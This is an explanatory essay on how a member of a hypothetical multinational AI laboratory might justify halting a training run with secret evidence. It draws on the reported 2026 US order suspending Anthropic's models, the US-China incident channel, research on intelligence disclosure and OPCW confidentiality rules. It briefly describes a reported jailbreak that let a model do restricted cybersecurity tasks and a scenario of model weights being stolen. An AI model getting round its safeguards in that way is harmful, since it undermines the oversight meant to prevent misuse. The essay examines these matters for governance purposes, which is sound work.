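# How a state can justify halting frontier AI work with evidence it cannot share

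## What it means to halt AI work on secret grounds

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Much of that work consists of training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A run is expensive, and nobody knows in advance exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Several states might therefore build such models together in one laboratory and give every member the right to ask for work to stop when it sees a danger. No multinational laboratory with such a right is publicly known, so anyone designing one has to reason from similar cases.

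A halt claim is a member's statement that specified AI work must stop, together with the grounds it offers. The member making the claim is the claimant. The affected members are the others, whose work would stop and who may want to contest the claim. When the claimant's best grounds are secret, sharing them would reveal things it has good reason to hide from its rivals in the laboratory. But if it withholds them, it is asking the others to abandon costly work on its word, and a member that only wanted to slow the others down could make the same request.

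### Five members and one training run

In a hypothetical case, five states, A to E, jointly fund and staff an AI laboratory and share its models. Some weeks into a large training run, A asks the others to stop it. A regards C as a rival and fears that anything B, D and E learn will eventually reach C. C can readily attribute the request to A's domestic AI programme, which gains from every week the joint run is paused. B, D and E have no firm view of the danger, but they have a strong interest in not wasting the money they have already spent.

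What A can safely show depends on the kind of evidence it has. Suppose A has intelligence, such as a report from a person inside C's government that C plans to copy the weights out of the laboratory and use them to attack computer networks. Disclosing the report would reveal to C that A knows its plans, and if only a dozen officials attended the meeting where they were discussed, C could start looking for the informant. Intelligence services withhold such details to protect "sources and methods", meaning the people, devices and techniques a state used to obtain its information.

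A capability finding, by contrast, is a test result showing what an AI model can do. For example, A's testers might find that a saved copy of the half-trained model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Disclosing this would put no informant at risk, but C would learn that the model is worth having for that purpose, and could see from the test's design how good A's testers are and which weaknesses they fail to look for. The finding is also hard to keep secret, because C belongs to the laboratory, has access to the same model, and could run a similar test tomorrow.

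Some evidence is secret because it contains hazardous detail, meaning technical information that would help almost anyone who held it cause serious harm. Examples include the attack code that the model wrote during A's test and instructions for making a pathogen. The need for secrecy here has little to do with rivalry. A would be unwise to give this information even to B, its ally, and has reason to limit how many of its own officials read it, since a careless reader can do as much damage as a hostile one.

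A single halt claim may draw on all of these, and A will usually do better if it separates them. For example, A might tell all four partners that the model broke into a test network, tell only B and D how the test worked, and show the attack code to nobody.

A's own secrecy rules will apply before any of the laboratory's. Classification is a government's grading of information by the harm that disclosing it would do. The United States uses the levels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret for information whose release could be expected to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A clearance is a government's decision, normally after a background check, that a person may hold information up to a given level. Under a further rule, called need to know, a person with a clearance may see secret information only if a task requires it. An official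 with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines, for example, may not read reports from informants in C.

These rules fit a five-state laboratory awkwardly. Each state issues its own clearances, so even C's most trusted official has none that A recognises, and A need not accept B's vetting either unless the two have agreed to recognise each other's. The affected members do have a need to know, because they must decide whether to stop a training run and clearly need the evidence to do so. A can accept this and still refuse to share the evidence, because it has not cleared the people who would read it.

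### Seeing the evidence, using it and believing it

A Top Secret marking is a judgement about the harm disclosure would do, not evidence that the contents are true. A worthless rumour from a well-placed informant may carry the same marking as a photograph. People who argue about secret evidence easily treat the marking as a sign of truth because they confuse three questions: who may see the evidence, whether the laboratory may act on it, and how much it proves.

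The answers to these questions are independent of each other. Suppose A lets B's representative read the informant's report. That settles access for B, but not whether the laboratory may stop C's work because of a document C has never seen. The members might have agreed that unseen evidence can support a pause of at most two weeks. They might also have agreed to stop for three days on A's word alone, in which case the laboratory acts on evidence that nobody outside A has seen. B's representative may also read the report and find it unconvincing, because the informant was repeating something a colleague had said at dinner.

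If C insists that evidence it cannot see must be worthless, it confuses access with proof and may talk the others out of heeding a real warning. A makes the opposite mistake when it treats the fact that B has seen the file as B's endorsement of it. A rule that the laboratory may use only evidence all five can read would be fair to C, but it would exclude most of what an intelligence service is likely to find out.

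### The order of 12 June 2026

The closest real case is an order the US government gave to Anthropic, an American AI developer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came three days after the company released Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it to a smaller group of users, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

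The affair began when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reported a possible jailbreak in Fable, meaning a way to get the model to do certain cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should prevent. According to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026), Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to senior officials, although the newspaper understood that he was worried about frontier models in general. Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further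 details.

The written order arrived at 5.21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited his legal powers, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg reporters who saw a copy (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other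 users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The only evidence officials offered was verbal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, one that works only in specific circumstances and leaves most of a model's safeguards in place. The company had also reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", and it warned that the standard behind this order would stop essentially all new releases by every frontier developer.

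Anthropic was defending its own product, so an outside opinion carries more weight. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, read Amazon's report at the company's request. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, she called the government's response wildly disproportionate because she thought Amazon had described a technique that defenders use. Her opinion is informed, but it covers only that report and not any other evidence officials may have held.

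Concern about Chinese access to Mythos may also have prompted the order, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's spokesperson told the outlet that the White House never raised this concern in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the government had formed its suspicion about Chinese access or what evidence supported it. Administration officials gave Axios another account for *They screwed us* (2026), accusing Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and of not taking the matter seriously. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, told Semafor that the administration had acted reluctantly. The Decoder relays one source's view that the escalation may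 have had less to do with the security risk than with bad relations between the company and the government.

Every kind of evidence from the five-member example seems to have been involved. The bypass method was hazardous detail, at least in the government's view. The demonstration of what Fable did without its safeguards was a capability finding, and any information about Chinese access would have been intelligence. Anthropic could contest the first two, apparently because Amazon had shared its work, but it had no way to contest the third. If Chinese access was the real ground, the company's rebuttal that Friday did not address it.

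Whether the government could act on such grounds at all was also disputed. A letter from Congress to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), described the order as a significant new use of export control powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis in the public record, but they knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

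Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that the company had committed to work on protocols and standards, but *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the remaining restrictions, 18 days after the first letter according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes him referring to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not explain in the quoted passage what had changed since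 12 June.

Officials and the company disagreed partly about how much danger justifies a stop. More disclosure would not have settled this, because they could have agreed on every line of the same report and still disagreed about withdrawing the models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that no developer can make a frontier model impossible to jailbreak, so a government has to decide how much imperfection it will accept.

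The case differs from the five-member example in three ways. First, one government acted against one company under its own law, backed by penalties. A has no such power over C, and must either persuade it or rely on a rule that C accepted beforehand. Second, the order stopped access to finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones, whereas A wants a training run to stop. Third, Anthropic was a domestic company that had submitted Fable's safeguards to government testers before the launch. Officials would presumably have risked less by showing Anthropic their evidence than A would by showing C, but they still put none of it in the letter.

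### The US-China incident channel

The nearest current arrangement between rival governments is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026. The two official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Each provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November, and for "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give.

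Little of this was clearer two months later. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let the governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public documents still did not show who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

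Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. None of these accounts mentions an agreed trigger for the incident channel or a rule for protecting information sent through it.

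Information about triggers therefore comes from outside experts. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or economies, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

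In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller structure modeled on the two countries' existing consultations on military encounters at sea. The governments would share definitions of AI incidents, exchange information routinely, follow notification procedures and jointly review each incident afterward. In the laboratory, such a review would let C contest A's grounds after the run had already stopped.

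Even if the channel were finished, using it would be less demanding than making or answering a halt claim. A government that reports an incident is mostly describing its own accident. It chooses what to reveal, and its message does not oblige the other side to stop anything. But A wants C to give up work that C values, and A's evidence may concern C's own conduct. Sharing secrets is already difficult when governments are only reporting incidents. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggested to EconoTimes that they might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, and warned that distrust could hold back even those.

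## Why a state may hide evidence it wants others to act on

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they withheld it. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, treats the episode as an example of a disclosure dilemma, in which a state wants others to act on what it knows but expects to be harmed by revealing it.

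### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson begin with the "incrimination benefit," which is what a state gains when others act on its information about another state's breach of an agreement. The state gains because those others can help stop or punish the offender. In the five-member laboratory, A's benefit is that the training run stops before C can copy the weights.

When a state reveals its information, the target learns how it has been watched and changes its behaviour. This is called an adaptation cost. People whose telephone calls have leaked will switch to another channel, and an informant may face expulsion, prison or death. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs taken by drones, and Serbian leaders then went back to the mass graves to destroy them and scatter the evidence, according to the published introduction to *Secrets in Global Governance*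 (2020). The United States also exposed its methods when it published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The pictures won President Kennedy support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge, but a CIA memorandum of March 1963 warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Carnegie and Carson think that scrubbing, the intelligence officers' term for publishing a conclusion without the details that would expose a source, usually fails. A state that accuses a rival has a stake in the outcome, and without the details nobody can check whether it is exaggerating. Others also need the details to investigate for themselves. Peacekeepers who hear only that one side has broken a ceasefire, for example, do not know where to look for confirmation.

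Sharing evidence only with trusted allies achieves little when a state needs wider support. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a governing board drawn from its member states. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with a raw intelligence file and still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on that board. Similarly, a state could show one ally all its evidence about frontier AI work and be no closer to persuading other states.

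Carnegie and Carson therefore expect the state to stay silent unless some international body can receive the evidence, check it and publish a conclusion while keeping the details secret. Such a body needs secure storage and a reputation for impartial technical judgement. In their sample of 106 international organisations, almost half have some procedure for handling confidential information.

The body does not have to keep secrets perfectly, because a state will share evidence whenever its expected gain exceeds the remaining risk. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its systems. The systems were still useful because they kept most others out. But if C is one of those few states, such systems would not protect A's informant.

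There is no dilemma when the target cannot change its behaviour or already knows how others observe it. A's capability finding comes close to this case, since C can test the same model itself.

Carnegie and Carson's theory is about broken rules, but a state can call for a halt without accusing anyone. A half-trained model may turn out to be dangerous even if no member has done anything wrong. State A still gains when the others agree to stop, so the argument still applies, although the risk of revealing hazardous detail is misuse rather than evasion.

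### Evidence from the nuclear inspectorate

The main test of the theory concerns the IAEA. Until 1991 its inspectors checked only sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War they found undeclared nuclear work in Iraq, and in 1993 the agency began a programme of reform. In an oral history interview for the Wilson Center, Hans Blix, the agency's director at the time, attributed the programme to the experience in Iraq. The agency also became better at protecting intelligence that members gave it.

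In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson use this improvement to test their argument. They compiled new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and examined what they call the full universe of nuclear proliferation cases. Their replication files include CIA records, IAEA documents and papers from three archives. They conclude that stronger protection led states to share more intelligence and led to fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

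The nuclear chapter of Carnegie and Carson's book lists fourteen countries and the years studied for each. For eight, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, those years end by 1991. Syria's begin in 2000. Only Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan appear both before and after the reforms, so only these five can be compared with their own past. That comparison rules out explanations based on something fixed about the country, such as its location. Declassified memoranda can help show motive if officials wrote down that they were withholding evidence to protect a source.

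The design is less able to separate the effect of better protection from that of other changes around 1991. The end of the Cold War left the United States as the only superpower, which made joint action against a violator easier to organise. The United States then had more to gain from sharing evidence, however well the agency protected it. Iraq had also alarmed many governments, and the wider reforms to inspection could have discouraged secret construction even without new intelligence.

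The number of hidden facilities is also hard to measure. The study counts suspected facilities, which are those somebody has detected or guessed at, so a lower count could mean that states built fewer secret sites or that they hid them better. Intelligence that a state never shared enters the data only if someone later releases the file, and files on recent cases are the most likely to remain closed. That would make states look more open after the reforms than they were, although some secret acts of sharing must be missing too. The study makes it plausible that safer handling leads states to share more evidence, but it gives weaker support to the claim that safer handling reduced the number of hidden facilities.

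The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia offers a partial check, because the United Nations created it after the Cold War ended. The United States at first refused to give the tribunal its intelligence on senior leaders. After the tribunal developed procedures for protecting confidential material, American officials supplied evidence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, as Carnegie and Carson recount. But the indictment came in May 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia, and by then Washington had a new reason to want him charged.

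### When silence has another cause

Outsiders cannot easily tell why a government is holding evidence back. In a dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its firms' costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a breach of trade rules.

A state may also keep evidence secret because it fears how other states will react to the news. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing one violation can provoke others. A government that learns that many states break a rule will expect less disgrace for breaking it too. If it learns that a neighbour is secretly building a nuclear weapon, it may want its own for self-defence.

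One model of this choice is a game with three players: an enforcer, a violator and an onlooker that cannot see what the violator has done. The enforcer gains from each state's compliance and loses a little by concealing a violation, since others may find out later. Suppose, for illustration, that it gains 10 points for each complying state and loses 1 for concealment. If exposure makes the violator back down, both states comply and the enforcer gets 20 points. If the violator persists and the onlooker follows its example, the enforcer gets nothing, whereas concealment would have kept the onlooker compliant and given the enforcer 9 points. If the violator persists but the onlooker would comply anyway, the enforcer gets 10 points from exposure and 9 from concealment. The enforcer therefore conceals a violation only when it cannot reverse it and exposure would lead the onlooker to violate too.

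Carnegie and Carson found in declassified American records on nuclear programmes from the late 1960s onward that officials hid evidence of a country's programme when they believed that it was irreversible and that other states would respond with their own. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other governments and organise punishment. Hiding evidence does harm in the long term, because states that suspect an enforcer of concealing violations are no longer reassured when it reports none.

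These findings make the 2019 study harder to interpret, since either motive could explain why Washington kept quiet about a particular programme. They also show a limit to what a secure body can achieve. Suppose A learns that C has already copied the weights, and A cannot get them back. If B, D and E find out, each may rush to copy them too. A may therefore decide to say nothing, and protecting the evidence better would not change that decision. Only a body that could act without announcing its conclusion might persuade A to share what it knows. The other members would be wrong to treat A's silence as a sign that C has behaved well.

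### Finding the same fact in the open

A can sometimes avoid the dilemma by re-sourcing its evidence, which means establishing the same fact through a second source that it can safely reveal. A uses the secret report to decide where to look, then shows its partners only what it found there by ordinary means.

The IAEA can combine secret and open material in this way. According to Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank's account of the IAEA's methods, the agency's file on a country may contain intelligence as well as the government's own declarations, inspectors' findings, commercial satellite images and data on nuclear trade. Carnegie and Carson point out that an organisation with the power to inspect can treat a confidential disclosure as a tip, send its own people, and share what they find instead of the disclosure itself.

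In the laboratory, A might ask the security staff to review every large transfer of data in the past month. If the logs show that someone on C's staff has been practising the export of very large files, A can show them to all five members without mentioning its informant. C can then examine the logs and offer an innocent explanation, which it could not do with a report it had not seen. It is easier to find shareable evidence of a model's capability, because the laboratory can run its own test on the saved copy of the model.

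However, much of what informants report does not appear in open sources. Commercial satellite images can show a data centre that C has built, but not a decision to run stolen weights there. Searching for open evidence to use instead also takes time, and A may have only days. An analyst who already knows the answer from a secret source will tend to see it in an ambiguous photograph, so A should ask someone who has not read the secret report whether the open evidence is convincing by itself.

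The search can also attract attention. If A buys satellite images of one ordinary-looking warehouse, or asks for the logs of a single account, C may wonder who suggested it. A review of every member's transfers takes longer but reveals less.

### What a halt claim gives away by itself

Even a body that never leaks cannot hide what its members do on its advice. C will know that the run has stopped, when A made the request, and exactly what A asked to stop. From this, C can infer what A knew.

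People already draw conclusions from a document's timing when they cannot judge its contents. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Mark Hibbs wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2012) that too little was known about the document for it to prove anything new about Iran, and that it was significant because it appeared during a renewed internal debate about the IAEA's work.

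Suppose C's officials discuss their plan on Monday and A makes its halt claim on Wednesday. C can infer that the news reached A within two days, probably through someone in the room or an intercepted message. If A waits a month, many more people will have heard of the plan and C will have no particular person to suspect, but the run will have continued in the meantime.

Precise details also narrow the list of possible sources. Hundreds of people might have told A that someone would try to remove the weights this spring, but only a handful could have named the night and the backup server. Yet those details would persuade D and E and let the security staff prevent the theft, so A's warning becomes less convincing and less useful with each one it leaves vague.

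C can also learn from A's choice of target. If C planned to copy two models and A asks for work to stop on only one, C may conclude that A has not discovered the other plan. A could disguise what it knows by asking for a broader halt, covering all work that produces saved copies of any model. The other members would then lose work to protect A's secret, and they would have more reason to suspect that A just wants to slow them down.

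C's investigators can combine these clues to narrow the search for the informant, even if no single clue is enough to identify that person. For each fact that A seems to know, they can list the people who could have revealed it, then look for names that appear on every list. If 12 officials attended Monday's meeting, 30 people knew about the backup server and 40 knew the date, perhaps only three people are on all three lists. Security officials often call this the mosaic effect, because the pieces form a picture together.

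The danger to the informant grows with each claim A makes. Suppose 1,000 people in C's government work on secret AI projects, and each claim contains something that only 100 of them could have known. C can list those 100 people for each claim. If innocent people were on each list by chance, then with three claims about one in a thousand of them would be on every list. C would be left with roughly two suspects, the informant and one innocent colleague. Real lists overlap more, because senior officials see most of what goes on, so C would probably need more than three claims. It could speed up the search by giving suspects different dates for the same plan and waiting to see which date A acted on.

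A therefore has to judge each disclosure together with everything C has learned from earlier ones. This is a legitimate reason for caution, but it is easy to abuse. Almost any fact might be the one C still needs, so a state could use this argument to refuse to share anything. A's refusal would be more credible if A could explain to someone its partners trust which facts it fears C would combine.

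### Who controls the supply of evidence

A confidential body can examine only the evidence its members choose to send. Carnegie and Carson warn that states can share or withhold evidence to influence which countries come under scrutiny. States have good reason to report their rivals and little reason to report themselves or their friends, whom they can usually influence in private. Outsiders cannot see what evidence a state has withheld.

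Suppose A has the best intelligence service of the five and B is its ally. A reports that C is planning to copy the weights, but never mentions that B tried to do the same last year. Even if everything A reports is true, the laboratory would keep stopping C's projects while leaving B's alone. Carnegie and Carson answer that a body's reputation depends on analysing fairly the information it receives, not on receiving a balanced supply. This answer works for false claims, since careful checking should expose many of them, but checking the reports a state sends won't reveal the true information it withholds.

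The IAEA has faced this complaint for years. Blix said in 2013 that the agency "must not be the prolonged arm of intelligence agencies", and he saw a danger in members passing on intelligence without revealing its source, according to Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA's use of Information* (2013). LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes a demand that the agency's board set rules for supplying and handling such material, to prevent misuse and protect the agency's independence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both inspectorates and intelligence services but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

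Members could reduce their dependence on A by letting the body collect evidence for itself. Carnegie and Carson observe that states rarely agree to this because they would be paying for an intelligence service that might one day investigate them. A joint AI laboratory has an advantage because it holds the model and the access logs. It can test the model and audit the logs without spying on any government. It would still need A, or another member with an informant present, to learn what C's officials said in a closed meeting.

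## How the chemical weapons treaty grades and guards members' secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants, where they learn things that governments and companies want to keep from their rivals, and many of those rivals are also members. A joint AI laboratory would have the same problem and could copy some of the OPCW's rules.

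The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets out the basic principles in a few pages of the treaty. The OPCW's *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) sets out the procedures. It is much longer, and is the latest version of a document that members first adopted in 1997.

### What counts as confidential

The OPCW protects secrets first by limiting what it collects. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record what they learn by chance if it has nothing to do with the treaty. Under its policy, inspectors may also have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind after visiting a building, because dust on them could reveal what a plant makes. The same restraint would help with halt claims. Someone examining A's report from an informant in C's government needs to know what C plans and how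 the informant was placed to learn it, but probably not the informant's name.

Under the OPCW's Annex, a state can designate information as confidential only if the information came from that state and is about it. Information that no state has designated becomes confidential only if the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state it is about or the mechanisms that implement the treaty. The Director-General also weighs whether disclosure would give somebody a selective advantage, and how much openness effective verification requires.

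These tests suit a government that opens its own factory to inspectors, but not A, whose report is about C, the accused state. A therefore has no right to designate the report as confidential. Under the Director-General's test, the relevant damage is to C or to the treaty's implementation, so A would have to argue that exposing an informant harms implementation by deterring other governments from reporting. That argument is reasonable, and the detailed policy does let the Director-General consider harm to any member. But A would depend on an official's judgement, whereas a state protecting its own factory has a right to designate its information as confidential. Members should be able to designate anything they supply to a laboratory as confidential, whoever it is about.

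### What a grade does

The OPCW's policy sorts confidential information into three grades by the harm that unauthorised disclosure could do. "OPCW Restricted" covers information whose disclosure would harm the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or the interests of a state, a company or a person. "OPCW Protected" covers information, such as unpublished details of a production process, whose disclosure may cause substantial damage to any of these. "OPCW Highly Protected" covers information whose disclosure would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy. Samples taken from an inspected site may get this grade.

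A state that supplies confidential information chooses its grade. If the state forgets to mark a document, the OPCW's Director-General applies a provisional grade and consults the state promptly. Nobody may change or remove the grade without the state's written consent, and it lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. Any other document that uses the information, such as a paper by an OPCW analyst, must normally carry at least the same grade.

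A high grade, like a Top Secret marking, does not mean the information is true. The policy defines information to include even material that is "incorrect, false or inaccurate".

A document's grade determines how people must store, copy and send it. For example, staff normally need a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and they must number each copy. Permission to read it is a separate decision based on need to know, and no official gets access by rank alone.

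Member states have a stronger claim to confidential data than any official. The OPCW's Annex entitles every member to the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying. These data include each state's declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty says all members must receive. The more detailed policy calls this an "unconditional" need to know. Even if a state marks its declaration Highly Protected, the OPCW will still supply it to other members, including hostile ones. The recipient must then protect the declaration about as well as it protects comparable secrets of its own.

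A raw intelligence report is not on the list of data that every member must receive, so A could try giving it to the OPCW's staff alone. If C then asked to see it to answer A's accusation, the OPCW's policy would require the Director-General to confirm that C needs it and to obtain the agreement of any state "to which the information refers and/or which has provided the information". C would agree, since the report is about C, but the words "and/or" leave it unclear whether A must agree too.

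The rules for releasing information outside the OPCW have a similar gap. One paragraph allows a release without further consultation if the state the information concerns consents. Another requires written consent from a state that supplied the information. These don't conflict when a government has described its own factory, because it is both supplier and subject. But C, as the subject of A's report, could cite the first paragraph and argue that its own consent was enough. A would want full supplier control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides whether others may pass it on.

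If the laboratory adopted the OPCW's rules, it would have to treat the claim differently from its sources. All five members could receive the statement of what must stop and why, since all five have to decide. The informant's report could stay under A's control.

### Showing evidence without giving it away

When the OPCW has to give confidential information to an outside body, such as the United Nations Security Council, its policy lets it attach conditions. A laboratory could use the same conditions among its own members.

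Staff can process the information into a less sensitive form. A's report might say that an official who attended Monday's meeting expects C to copy the weights to a particular backup server on the 14th. The version for C could say only that A has reason to expect an attempt to remove the weights this month. This protects the informant, but Carnegie and Carson expect this kind of scrubbing to fail. Staff can also keep the sensitive parts in a separate annex, so that most readers see an otherwise complete document.

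Other conditions limit what a reader can take away. The OPCW can limit access to the length of a meeting, project a document on a screen without handing out copies, or require the recipient to return or destroy the material after a set period. These conditions work best when the material is long and complicated. C's delegate could watch a recording of the model breaking into a test network and still be unable to reconstruct the attack from memory. But an informant's report may contain just one dangerous fact, such as a date, that the delegate can remember. When papers are returned, A can count the pages but cannot tell whether somebody photographed them.

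### Staff, leaks and intruders

The OPCW's Annex requires the organisation to give a state 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory. This reassures a government that has opened its factories, but it would harm A. A file about C's plans concerns activities on C's territory, so C would learn who was about to read it, and A might have to wait a month before anyone could. The laboratory could avoid both problems by agreeing on a standing group of cleared readers before any claim arose, so that C would learn nothing about a particular case from a notice.

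Employees also sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The treaty's own ban on disclosure continues after they leave and has no stated end. Five years might be long enough to protect an industrial process that will soon be obsolete, but an informant could remain in danger for decades.

The OPCW keeps a record of who has had access to each confidential item and when, which helps it trace a leak. The Director-General must investigate whenever a member alleges one. Under the OPCW's policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, intentional or not, and mishandling a document is a violation if it creates a clear risk of disclosure. If there is enough evidence for a case, the Director-General can restrict a suspect's access or suspend them during the investigation. The full report goes to the people and states directly involved, and any other member can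 request a version without the secrets. Staff who break the rules face disciplinary measures. In serious cases the Director-General can also waive their immunity so a national court can try them.

The rules are weaker when a member state is responsible for a breach. The state must help the investigation and take appropriate legal action, and the Director-General may raise the matter with the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states that oversees the OPCW's work. Disputes can go to the Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members, four from each of five regions, serve in a personal capacity. The commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it can recommend further action, but its recommendations are not binding. It can impose a binding settlement between two states only if both have agreed to accept one.

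The OPCW's Annex also exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. If an employee exposed A's informant, the employee might be dismissed and prosecuted, but A could not claim damages from the OPCW and would bear most of the harm itself. Such an exemption may be unavoidable, since few states would fund a body that could owe one of them an unlimited sum.

An organisation can also use breach rules unfairly against its own staff. A letter in *Latest Communication with the new OPCW Director General* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled in favour of Brendan Whelan, a former OPCW inspector, early in 2026. According to the letter, the tribunal found that the OPCW had unlawfully sanctioned him for alleged breaches of confidentiality connected with its investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria,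 and awarded him damages and costs. The letter's writers are campaigners who reject the OPCW's conclusions about Douma, and the ruling does not by itself show that those conclusions were wrong. But the laboratory's cleared readers would be less likely to disagree openly if they thought they might be accused of leaking.

In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers that April. It said they had parked a hired car near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then helping to investigate the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which had taken place weeks earlier. Russia denied wrongdoing. It was an OPCW member at the time with a seat on the Executive Council, and first lost that seat in 2023, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank. Membership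 therefore does not stop a state from trying to steal what the rules withhold from it. C would have an easier task than those officers, because its staff already work inside the laboratory.

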